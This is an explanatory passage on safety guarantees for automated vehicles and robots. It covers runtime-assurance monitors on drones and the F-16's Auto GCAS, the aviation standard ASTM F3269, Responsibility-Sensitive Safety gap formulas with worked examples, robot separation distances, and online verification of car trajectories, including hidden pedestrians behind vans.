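Desai and colleagues tested runtime assurance on a drone patrolling a simulated city, and also flew a real drone. The simulation ran the drone's actual autopilot software, but under favorable conditions. Every obstacle was stationary and mapped, there was no wind, and the researchers assumed an accurate state estimate. Separate monitors guarded the route planner, the low-level flight controller and the battery. The researchers planted bugs in the planner so that it sometimes produced routes through obstacles.

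On a short course of four waypoints, the untrusted flight controller took 10 seconds on average but risked collisions. The fallback controller took 24 seconds. With the monitor switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. A fallback controller took over 109 times, averting a potential failure each time. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

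In all 34 cases, the monitor correctly signaled the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback controller soon enough. If the crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, the fallback controller was too late in nearly a quarter of the cases where the drone needed it. The proof assumes that every component runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating-system timers used in the test could not ensure. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for later work.

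Moving obstacles require a further assumption about how they will move. Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their monitor computes the car's reachable set under the proposed command and switches if it overlaps an obstacle or the predicted positions of an opponent. The prediction assumes that the opponent keeps its speed and direction for a short time. If the opponent brakes or swerves instead, it may end up outside the predicted positions.

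### Pulling up at the last instant

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

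Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* describes a system, developed with the US Air Force and NASA, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. The software combines the aircraft's position and motion with a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it commands a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The pilot can override the system.

The system waits as long as it can before intervening because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), so the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that early or unnecessary interventions, which engineers call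 *nuisances*, disrupt the pilot's work and damage trust in the system. It describes a good intervention as "timely and aggressive".

The harder the aircraft pulls up, the later the system can take over. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, levelling out at 5 g takes roughly 1,000 feet of height, ignoring the roll and the time needed to build up the force. At 3 g it takes about twice as much, so a gentler system would have to interrupt the pilot much earlier. But waiting leaves less room for errors in the aircraft's position or the map. On airliners, the usual system for avoiding mid-air collisions warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* explains, but does not take control.

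Flight tests of Auto GCAS ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service in 2014, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon get the system too, and that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said on 2 December 2026 that it had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft. The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

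For comparison, the US Air Force lost 24 lives in 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, according to the trade site DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the system's developers, forecasts in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent an estimated 98 per cent of such deaths. A count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act. Still, in a case like the one over Arizona, with an unconscious pilot and a jet diving at the ground, the jet would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

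Auto GCAS is strong evidence for the override mechanism but weak evidence about perception, because it does not have to recognise anything. Its hazard is the ground, which does not move and is mapped before take-off, and the system locates itself with the help of GPS, according to AFRL. It also uses no machine learning. A robotaxi has to detect hazards that cannot be mapped in advance, such as a child stepping into the road.

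### What the aviation standard requires

The main published standard for this architecture is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It replaced the 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active. It is mainly for drones, but designers may also apply it to crewed aircraft.

The standard requires two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it means the runtime assurance system has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback controller, which the standard calls a recovery function. The boundaries must be far enough apart for the recovery to finish before the system reaches the outer one, so designers must measure every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

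Designers must also work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in all winds but the recovery function works only in light ones, the system offers protection only in light winds, and operators may not rely on it in stronger ones. Exactly one controller must supply the output at any time, and switching between controllers must not cause harmful jolts.

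ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent chattering and avoid using runtime assurance to excuse a badly designed controller. It leaves the rate and most other numbers to the designer.

The most important requirement for perception is that the monitor and the recovery function use only data that has passed checks for validity and consistency. ASTM's example is a compass reading, which has to lie between 0 and 360 degrees. Comparing several sensors can catch subtler errors. But a list of detected objects can be in the right format, arrive on time and agree with earlier lists even though a pedestrian is missing from all of them.

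### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state holds only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The system starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, and stays within the conditions for which engineers designed the monitor and the fallback controller.
2. The state estimate is exact, or its error has a known bound for which the monitor or filter allows.
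3. The definition of "unsafe" covers every relevant hazard, and the monitor has the correct position of each one. A missed pedestrian violates this condition.
4. The vehicle moves as the model predicts. Grip, braking, wind and load stay within the assumed limits.
5. Other road users or aircraft stay within the behaviour that the monitor assumes.
6. The monitor allows for every command that the untrusted controller could issue before the next check.
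7. The fallback controller keeps the system safe from every state in the protected set for as long as necessary, and the sensors, brakes and other equipment it needs still work, even if a sensor failure caused the switch.
8. A safety filter always has at least one permissible command, or a fallback controller to take over when it has none.
9. The monitor, the switch and the fallback controller contain no relevant errors. If a monitor is only usually right, an untrusted controller that keeps proposing commands has more chances to get an unsafe one accepted.
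10. Each of these components runs on time.
11. The untrusted controller cannot bypass the switch, alter the monitor or corrupt the data that the monitor uses.

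## What does a safety envelope guarantee?

A monitor can protect a vehicle in traffic only if it assumes some limit on what other road users will do. A *safety envelope* turns such assumptions into explicit limits on distance, speed or position that the vehicle must stay within. Envelopes combine proactive and reactive safety. For example, a car proactively keeps its distance from the car in front in case that car brakes, and reacts by braking if the gap still gets too small.

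The best-known envelope for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and they wanted a rule that engineers could verify mathematically because demonstrating safety through test driving is so slow. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, and that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

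### The gap to the car in front

Suppose one car follows another along a straight lane. RSS requires a gap large enough to prevent a collision in the worst case within stated limits. The lead car brakes at no more than b_max. The following car accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

If the follower starts at speed v_r, it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² during the response time and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). So far, this is the warehouse robot's switching condition, with the response time in place of the monitor's cycle. Unlike a wall, though, a lead car at speed v_f travels another v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops, so the follower can subtract that distance:

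d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s, and the lead car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

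While the gap is at least that large, the follower may drive as it likes. Once the gap becomes too small, the follower has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the *proper response*. It prevents a collision because the gap was still just large enough when the response time began. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers a journey of any length. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

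*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the rule for cars in a single lane with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and confirms that no collisions can occur in the model. The rule also fits the Simplex architecture. In the version that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes, the required gap is the switching condition, and the fallback controller carries out the proper response.

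The original proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, the formula requires no gap, because the follower's stopping distance is so much shorter. But the follower would hit the lead car before they stopped, because it responds half a second late. The paper's corrected formula gives the gap it needs, about 1.9 metres. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the research and employed Weast.

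### A promise about blame

RSS guarantees that a car that follows its rules will not *cause* a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a road user responsible only for failing to make the proper response. The car can still be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, cannot stop one of them from driving into it. They point out that avoiding such positions would mean "staying in the parking lot". They also prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

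In one example, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

In some collisions, it isn't clear that anyone is responsible. RSS lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. In the earlier example of the broken-down truck, the car behind may therefore hit the truck without breaking a rule, while the driver ahead swerves in time and is not in the collision. Without this assumption, a car at 30 m/s would need a gap of at least 45 metres, even if it could brake at 10 m/s² with no delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a large gap as impractical because drivers on motorways commonly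 leave much less.

They treat a child hidden behind a parked car in a similar way. The software assumes a maximum speed at which a hidden person might enter the road, which can vary with the place and who has priority. In their example, the car may assume that the child will not step into its path. On that assumption, a car passing the queue of vehicles in Santa Monica would not have needed to slow down for a hidden child, and could have hit the girl without being to blame under RSS. If the limit were based on how fast children run, the car might have had to slow down considerably.

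One objection is that a child's injuries are the same whoever is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that driving becomes impossible if a car must allow for the worst that everyone else could do. They also require a car to brake or swerve for someone who breaks the rules, if it can do so without causing another collision. That requirement helps after the child has appeared, but the car's speed before then depends on the assumed limit, so whoever chooses the limit also decides how much risk the child bears.

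### A small error in the measurements

The proof applies to the true positions and speeds, but the monitor has only measurements of them. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, and the sensors overstate the gap by 2 metres and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s.

| | True value | Value the monitor uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 36.0 m | 38.0 m |
| Lead car's speed | 20 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 37.8 m |
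| Result | 4.4 m too close | Safe, with 0.2 m to spare |

The monitor makes no arithmetic error and classifies the situation as safe. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows, the follower will hit the stationary lead car at about 21 km/h.

An error of one metre in the measured gap changes the safety margin by one metre. An error in speed matters more at higher speeds, because the formula squares the speed. Overstating the lead car's speed by 1 m/s reduces the required gap by 2.6 metres at 20 m/s and by 4.4 metres at 35 m/s. Understating the gap or the lead car's speed only makes the car stay further back than it needs to. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but not for a lead car that the perception software has missed.

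Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that ordinary errors in sensor measurements are unlikely to be dangerous, because a car that drives comfortably usually stays far from the limit. Whether it does depends on the parameters. One of their example driving goals is to follow another car at a distance of two seconds, which at 20 m/s is 40 metres, slightly less than the 40.4 metres required here. If the follower could count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would fall to 22 metres, and following at two seconds would leave a margin of 18 metres.

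The size of an error can be a poor guide to its importance. A car travelling at 30 m/s detects a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, but the measured position is off by 5 metres, just over 3 per cent of the distance. If the error is sideways, it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane, where the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately, or out of the way at the side of the road.

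For larger failures, they distinguish a miss, where the system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a ghost, where it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost can also cause harm if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind. They propose building three sensing systems on different technologies and treating a situation as safe only when at least two of them classify it as safe. Bad weather may blind a camera but not a radar, while stray metal objects may disrupt the radar but not the camera. The benefit depends on the systems rarely making the same mistake at the same time, which is a statistical assumption and not part of the envelope's proof. In the worked example, if two of the three systems overstated the gap and speed in the same way, they would outvote the correct one.

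Li, Wu and colleagues argue in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* that RSS does not consider perceptual risks. This criticism is fair for the distance formula, which has no term for measurement error, but too strong for the 2017 paper as a whole. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) enlarge the envelope so that the probability that it is too small stays below a chosen threshold. Koopman and colleagues keep probabilities out of the formula because including them would undermine the main attraction of RSS, which is that engineers can prove it. But they accept that a run of wildly wrong measurements is always possible, so no proof about a real car can be perfect.

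### Who chooses the numbers?

Even with perfect sensors, the required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking and response time. The table shows variations on the original example, with both cars still travelling at 20 m/s.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Original example | 40.4 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s², like the lead car | 12.8 m |
| Lead car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
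| Lead car may stop dead | 65.4 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |
| Follower on ice brakes at 2 m/s², lead car still at 8 m/s² | 95.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the software assumes other cars can brake extremely hard, its assumptions will rarely be wrong, but the car will stay so far back that it disrupts traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values, with different ones for wet, icy or snowy roads.

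Koopman and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of values can work. A lead car may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted, and a splash from a puddle may weaken the follower's brakes. On the same stretch of snowy road, the lead car may brake in a cleared wheel track while the follower slides on ice beside it. A boulder falling onto the road could stop the lead car faster than any brakes. For two cars at 25 m/s, their calculated gaps range from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a car with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a car with excellent grip. Other drivers would not tolerate a 727-metre gap on a warm summer day.

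Their answer is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and prove the envelope safe within each one. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has selected the right category. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a car that fails to recognise ice will rely on a proof for different road conditions. But the car can switch category as a precaution. It could slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather without having detected any ice, or slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow. How cautiously it passes parked cars would likewise depend on the time of day and whether children are nearby. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between categories for later work.

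The engineering body IEEE has tried to settle at least which assumptions a developer must make. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, covers models of safe driving in general, not only RSS. IEEE's overview of the standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). For each of several common situations, including a junction where something hides other road users, the standard lists quantities for which the developer must assume limits. For a car following another, these include how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include walking speed, how quickly the person might change direction, and reaction time.

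The standard lists the quantities, but developers choose the values, and those in the research vary widely. The overview lists average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crosswalks and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for someone crossing elsewhere at a junction. One set of sources gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. In half a second, a person moving at 1.5 m/s gets 75 centimetres out from behind a van, while one moving at 4.6 m/s gets 2.3 metres out, which is well into a car's path.

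At the time of the overview, regulators had fixed very few values. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping classifies braking by the automated car above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A later document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and checking values, and IEEE (2024) lists it as active. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the original standard.

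Neither IEEE 2846 nor its amendment deals with faulty measurements. According to IEEE's working group page, perception and prediction errors are out of scope, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could therefore fully comply with the standard and still build the monitor in the worked example, which reports a safe gap when the car is 4.4 metres too close.

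### Robots that slow down for people

Factory robots have a safety envelope that allows for measurement error. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor tracks how close people are to the robot, which slows down as they approach and stops before they can reach it. ISO, the international standards body, set out the method in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes much of the specification as requirements. ISO (2025) still describes the specification as a complement to the standard.

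The specification defines a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. With constant speeds before braking, the formula in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) comes to

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks towards the robot while it reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). If nothing measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 m/s.
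- v_rT_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The opening terms resemble the RSS formula, but they assume the person keeps walking towards the robot, so they subtract nothing. The last two terms have no counterpart in RSS. If a scanner can misplace a person by 10 centimetres, the robot must leave 10 centimetres more room to stop.

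*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* applies the formula to the UR10e, a common robot arm. With a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, the separation distance is 236 millimetres, excluding C and Z_d. The robot's position uncertainty contributes only 0.05 millimetres. The stopping distance looks too short, since the example also gives the arm a speed of 5 m/s. An arm that slowed from that speed at a constant rate over 100 milliseconds would travel 250 millimetres, raising the total to about 436 millimetres.

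The person's position is much harder to measure than the robot's. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) separates the error in locating a worker from the delay in detecting one. An extra tenth of a second of delay adds 16 centimetres to the required separation to allow for the person's walking, plus whatever distance the robot covers in that time. A camera-based system for a smaller arm, in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), needed a separation of about 800 millimetres even though the arm moved at only 0.5 m/s.

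A laser scanner often monitors two zones around the robot, an outer warning zone and an inner protective zone. In the factory cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot works at normal speed while both zones are empty and stops when someone enters the protective zone. As a person crosses the warning zone towards the robot, its speed falls linearly from normal to zero. If the protective zone ends at 1 metre and the warning zone at 2 metres, the robot moves at a quarter of its normal speed when a person is 1.25 metres away.

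This envelope guarantees that the robot will have stopped before a person reaches it, even if the person is careless or breaks the rules. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who walks into a stationary robot or moves faster than the formula assumes. A person running at 3 m/s would get about 15 centimetres closer to the UR10e than planned while the robot reacted and stopped.

Z_d also does not cover a person whom the sensor fails to detect, because it measures how far off a detected position may be. Manufacturers address that danger separately with sensors and control systems that meet the reliability requirements of another standard, ISO 13849. They also have advantages over carmakers, because a robot arm can usually stop without being hit from behind and engineers can mount the scanner where nothing blocks its view.

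## How is a planned movement verified before it is carried out?

Unlike a factory robot, a car can't always stop safely where it is, for example halfway across a junction. It needs a safe place to stop and a clear path to get there, and it has to find both before it enters the junction. In *online verification*, software checks each short piece of planned movement just before the car carries it out, and rejects any piece that would leave the car without a safe way to stop.

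*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports tests of an early form of the method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) describes a later version, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and reports tests on a BMW 7-series.

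### One planning cycle

The car's ordinary motion planner proposes an *intended path*, which sets out where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. The planner aims for a comfortable ride and assumes that everyone else will do the most likely thing. The verification software doesn't rely on that assumption. In each cycle, it takes four steps:

1. For every road user that the sensors have detected, it computes the reachable set, which here means everywhere that person or vehicle could lawfully be at each moment.
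2. It works out how far the car can follow the intended path and still have a way to avoid all of those sets.
3. From that point, it plans a *fail-safe path*, which also avoids the reachable sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. This is usually a stop, and sometimes a swerve followed by a stop.
4. If it finishes both parts in time, the car may drive the verified stretch of the intended path. If not, the car completes the last stretch that passed and then follows the fail-safe path attached to it.

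Reachable sets grow quickly. Under the limits in Pek and Althoff's tests, a car can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² and goes no faster than 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). If it is driving at 10 m/s, it will be between 7.5 and 12.4 metres further on after one second, and between 10 and 40 metres further on after three. Requiring the whole intended path to avoid such large sets would reject many ordinary plans, so the software verifies only a short stretch at a time.

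The fail-safe path has to end in what Pek and Althoff call an *invariably safe set*, a control-invariant set that the software recomputes as traffic moves. Computing the whole set takes too long, but in 2018 Pek and Althoff showed how to compute a large part of it with effort proportional to the number of road users. In every state in this part, the car has room either to brake behind the vehicle in front or to swerve into the next lane. With the limits in their tests, a car at 13.9 m/s needs 28 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle but only 17 metres to move over a full lane, so it can start swerving later than it could start braking if the next lane is free.

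Online verification is proactive because, before anyone has pulled out or braked, it makes sure the vehicle will be able to stop. But it delays the stop until the last possible moment, as Auto GCAS in the F-16 delays its pull-up, because designers usually want a safety system to interfere as little as possible.

### From one cycle to the next

Pek's doctoral dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), proves that the car stays safe from cycle to cycle. The argument resembles the one for runtime assurance but uses paths instead of single states.

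At the start, the car is standing somewhere safe, and its stored fail-safe path is to stay there. If the software has verified a new stretch by the time the car reaches the end of the current one, the car drives the new stretch, with a new fail-safe path ready for its end. Otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous cycle. That path is still clear as long as other road users have acted lawfully, because the software checked it against everything they could lawfully do. The path also ends in an invariably safe state, so the car remains safe after completing it.

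A car that has started a fail-safe stop doesn't have to finish it. The planner keeps proposing new paths, and the car resumes its journey as soon as one of them passes verification.

The planner is the untrusted part here, and as with runtime assurance, the proof doesn't depend on how that part works. Pek tested this with deliberately bad planners.

### Tests with a reckless planner

In August 2018, Pek's team ran 127 experiments with the BMW on a closed track. In one, the planner chose random speeds, steered the car from side to side, and accelerated it to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a parked car without reacting to the dummy. Seven seconds into the run, the BMW switched to the fail-safe path and stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another run, when a simulated car cut in from about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration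 of up to 4.1 m/s².

The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, some of them in heavy rain. But the foam dummies on the track stood still, and all other moving cars and pedestrians were simulated, so the experiments tested planning and vehicle control much more than perception.

The researchers simulated busier scenes using recordings of real traffic in and around Munich. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), which announced a paper on this work in Nature Machine Intelligence, quotes Althoff as saying that the software prevented accidents in these simulations without any loss of driving performance. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London made a narrower claim in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, describing collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

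Pek's dissertation describes three of these replays. In one, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For three seconds, the software could not verify the turn, so the car followed its fail-safe path and stopped short of the junction. It turned once a cyclist had passed. Pek then substituted a planner that ignored all other road users. The car still made the turn safely, but braked more sharply, at up to 6 m/s². In a replay with a pedestrian crossing the road, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner and 6.09 m/s with the normal one. The recorded road users could not react to the simulated car, so the replays do not show whether its sudden braking would have caused problems for traffic behind it.

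Pek and Althoff also looked at how often the software would intervene in ordinary driving. One afternoon in March 2019, a person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times. The software later checked the driver's inputs as if a planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6 per cent.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
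|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed in a safe situation | 14 | False alarm |
| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | False alarm |

It is debatable whether the 18 cases of high uncertainty were false alarms, because the software could not rule out a collision but one was not necessarily likely. Counting them would raise the total from 54 to 72. Most false alarms would have been mild, since even the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. A drive of about 23 minutes can roughly indicate how often the software interferes, but not how many crashes it would prevent.

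### Someone behind the van

The method so far starts from road users that the sensors have detected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three Waymo crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other road user. To allow for such cases, the software can add hypothetical road users. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) places them in the area that the sensors cannot see. Their positions and speeds are unknown, so the software uses upper and lower limits and expands their reachable sets in the same way as those of detected road users. A planner that used these sets avoided every collision in three scenarios at junctions with blocked views.

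Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and someone may step out in front of the van. The car can see a narrow strip of road beside its path, but the van hides everything beyond that strip. A hidden person would be most dangerous at the strip's far edge. If we use values from Pek and Althoff's tests, the person moves at up to 2 m/s, and the car starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 4 m/s². At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the car needs 4.6 metres to stop. The software runs a check every 0.2 seconds.

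At the first check, the car is 6 metres from the line where a hidden person might cross, and the visible strip is 1 metre wide and empty. A hidden person could be in the car's path in 0.5 seconds, and the front of the car would reach the line in 1.2 seconds, so the software cannot verify that driving past is safe. It can verify that driving for one more cycle is safe, because the car will then be 5 metres from the line and still able to stop before it.

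At the second check, the hidden person may have come 0.4 metres closer, so the reachable set begins 0.6 metres from the car's path. But the sensors now show an empty strip 1.1 metres wide, so the software removes that part of the set and moves the hypothetical person back to 1.1 metres. That person could still be in the path in 0.55 seconds, and the car would need a second to reach the line. Another cycle at this speed would bring the car within 4 metres of the line, too close to stop before it. The car therefore begins its stored stop, which would end about 40 centimetres short of the line. As the car creeps forward, the sensors cover more of the area in front of the van, and the software moves the hypothetical person back until it can verify that driving past is safe.

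How fast could the car pass without braking? At the last point where it can still stop, its front must be able to reach the line before the person does. At speed v, the front needs 0.3 + v/8 seconds from that point. If the visible strip has width s and the person's top speed is p, the person needs s/p seconds. The highest steady speed is therefore

v = 8(s/p − 0.3).

| Width of the empty strip | Car's speed if a person moves at up to 2 m/s | Car's speed if a person moves at up to 4.6 m/s |
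|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 6 km/h | Cannot pass |
| 1.5 m | 13 km/h | Under 1 km/h |
| 2.0 m | 20 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 3.0 m | 35 km/h | 10 km/h |

The formula doesn't account for anyone who walks into the side of the car after its front has passed. The faster pedestrian's speed is the maximum in IEEE's overview for someone crossing at a junction away from the crosswalk. A car that allowed for a pedestrian that fast behind every van would barely move along a street of parked vehicles, which is the over-defensive driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid. Assuming that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s lets traffic flow, but it doesn't cover a running child.

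Remembering what the sensors saw earlier can make the hidden set much smaller. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) sets out the rule behind the second check in the van example:

H_new = R(H_old) \ F.

H_old is the set of places where someone could have been hidden at the previous check, R(H_old) contains everywhere they could have reached since, and F is the area that the sensors now show to be free. The backslash means that the software removes F. Nyberg and colleagues also add road users whom the sensors detected earlier but who are now out of view.

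Suppose that two seconds ago, before the van blocked its view, the car could see the pavement and the gap in front of the van, and the nearest place it could not see was 10 metres from its path. Someone moving at 2 m/s could have covered only 4 metres since then, so they would still be at least 6 metres from the path. Software that considers only the current view would have to allow for someone 1 metre away.

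According to *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), one earlier method assumed that an object could emerge at top speed at any moment, and a later one used successive observations to lower the assumed speed. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies a stricter test, keeping a hypothetical vehicle only if some physically possible movement would have kept it out of sight in every earlier frame checked. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a safety filter that checks a backup manoeuvre against everywhere a hidden obstacle could go.

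### Slowing down before the crest

A filter that allows for hidden vehicles can keep a car safe but make the ride very uncomfortable. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. Near the top, its view of the road shrinks from 50 metres to 15, and another vehicle may be standing just out of sight. With their planning delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the sight-distance formula limits the car to about 11 m/s when it can see only 15 metres ahead.

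One experiment compared three versions of the same planner. The first accounted only for visible vehicles. It kept its speed and could not stop when a stationary vehicle came into view.

The second had a safety filter that accounted for possible hidden vehicles. The filter changed nothing for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not there was anything beyond the crest. The car stopped just in time if there was a vehicle, but if the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter restrained it again.

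The third version made the filter's check part of the planning. It kept a possible path only if the path avoided the visible vehicles, assuming they moved as expected (the "hope" condition). The path also had to end in a state from which a full stop would prevent a collision whatever might happen, even if a hidden vehicle was beyond the crest (the "prepare" condition). The car slowed down smoothly before the crest, and the filter never had to intervene.

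The second and third versions both avoided a collision, so the benefit of planning ahead in this test was a smoother ride. On a real road, it might also prevent rear-end collisions caused by braking hard for no visible reason. The simulation covered one lane and one crest, and the planner was given the road's shape in advance, so it could predict how its view would shrink.

### Two futures, one first second

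The third planner uses *contingency planning*, as in the earlier highway example, where a car in the next lane may or may not cut in. Its plans form a tree, with a shared first stretch and then a branch for each possible future.

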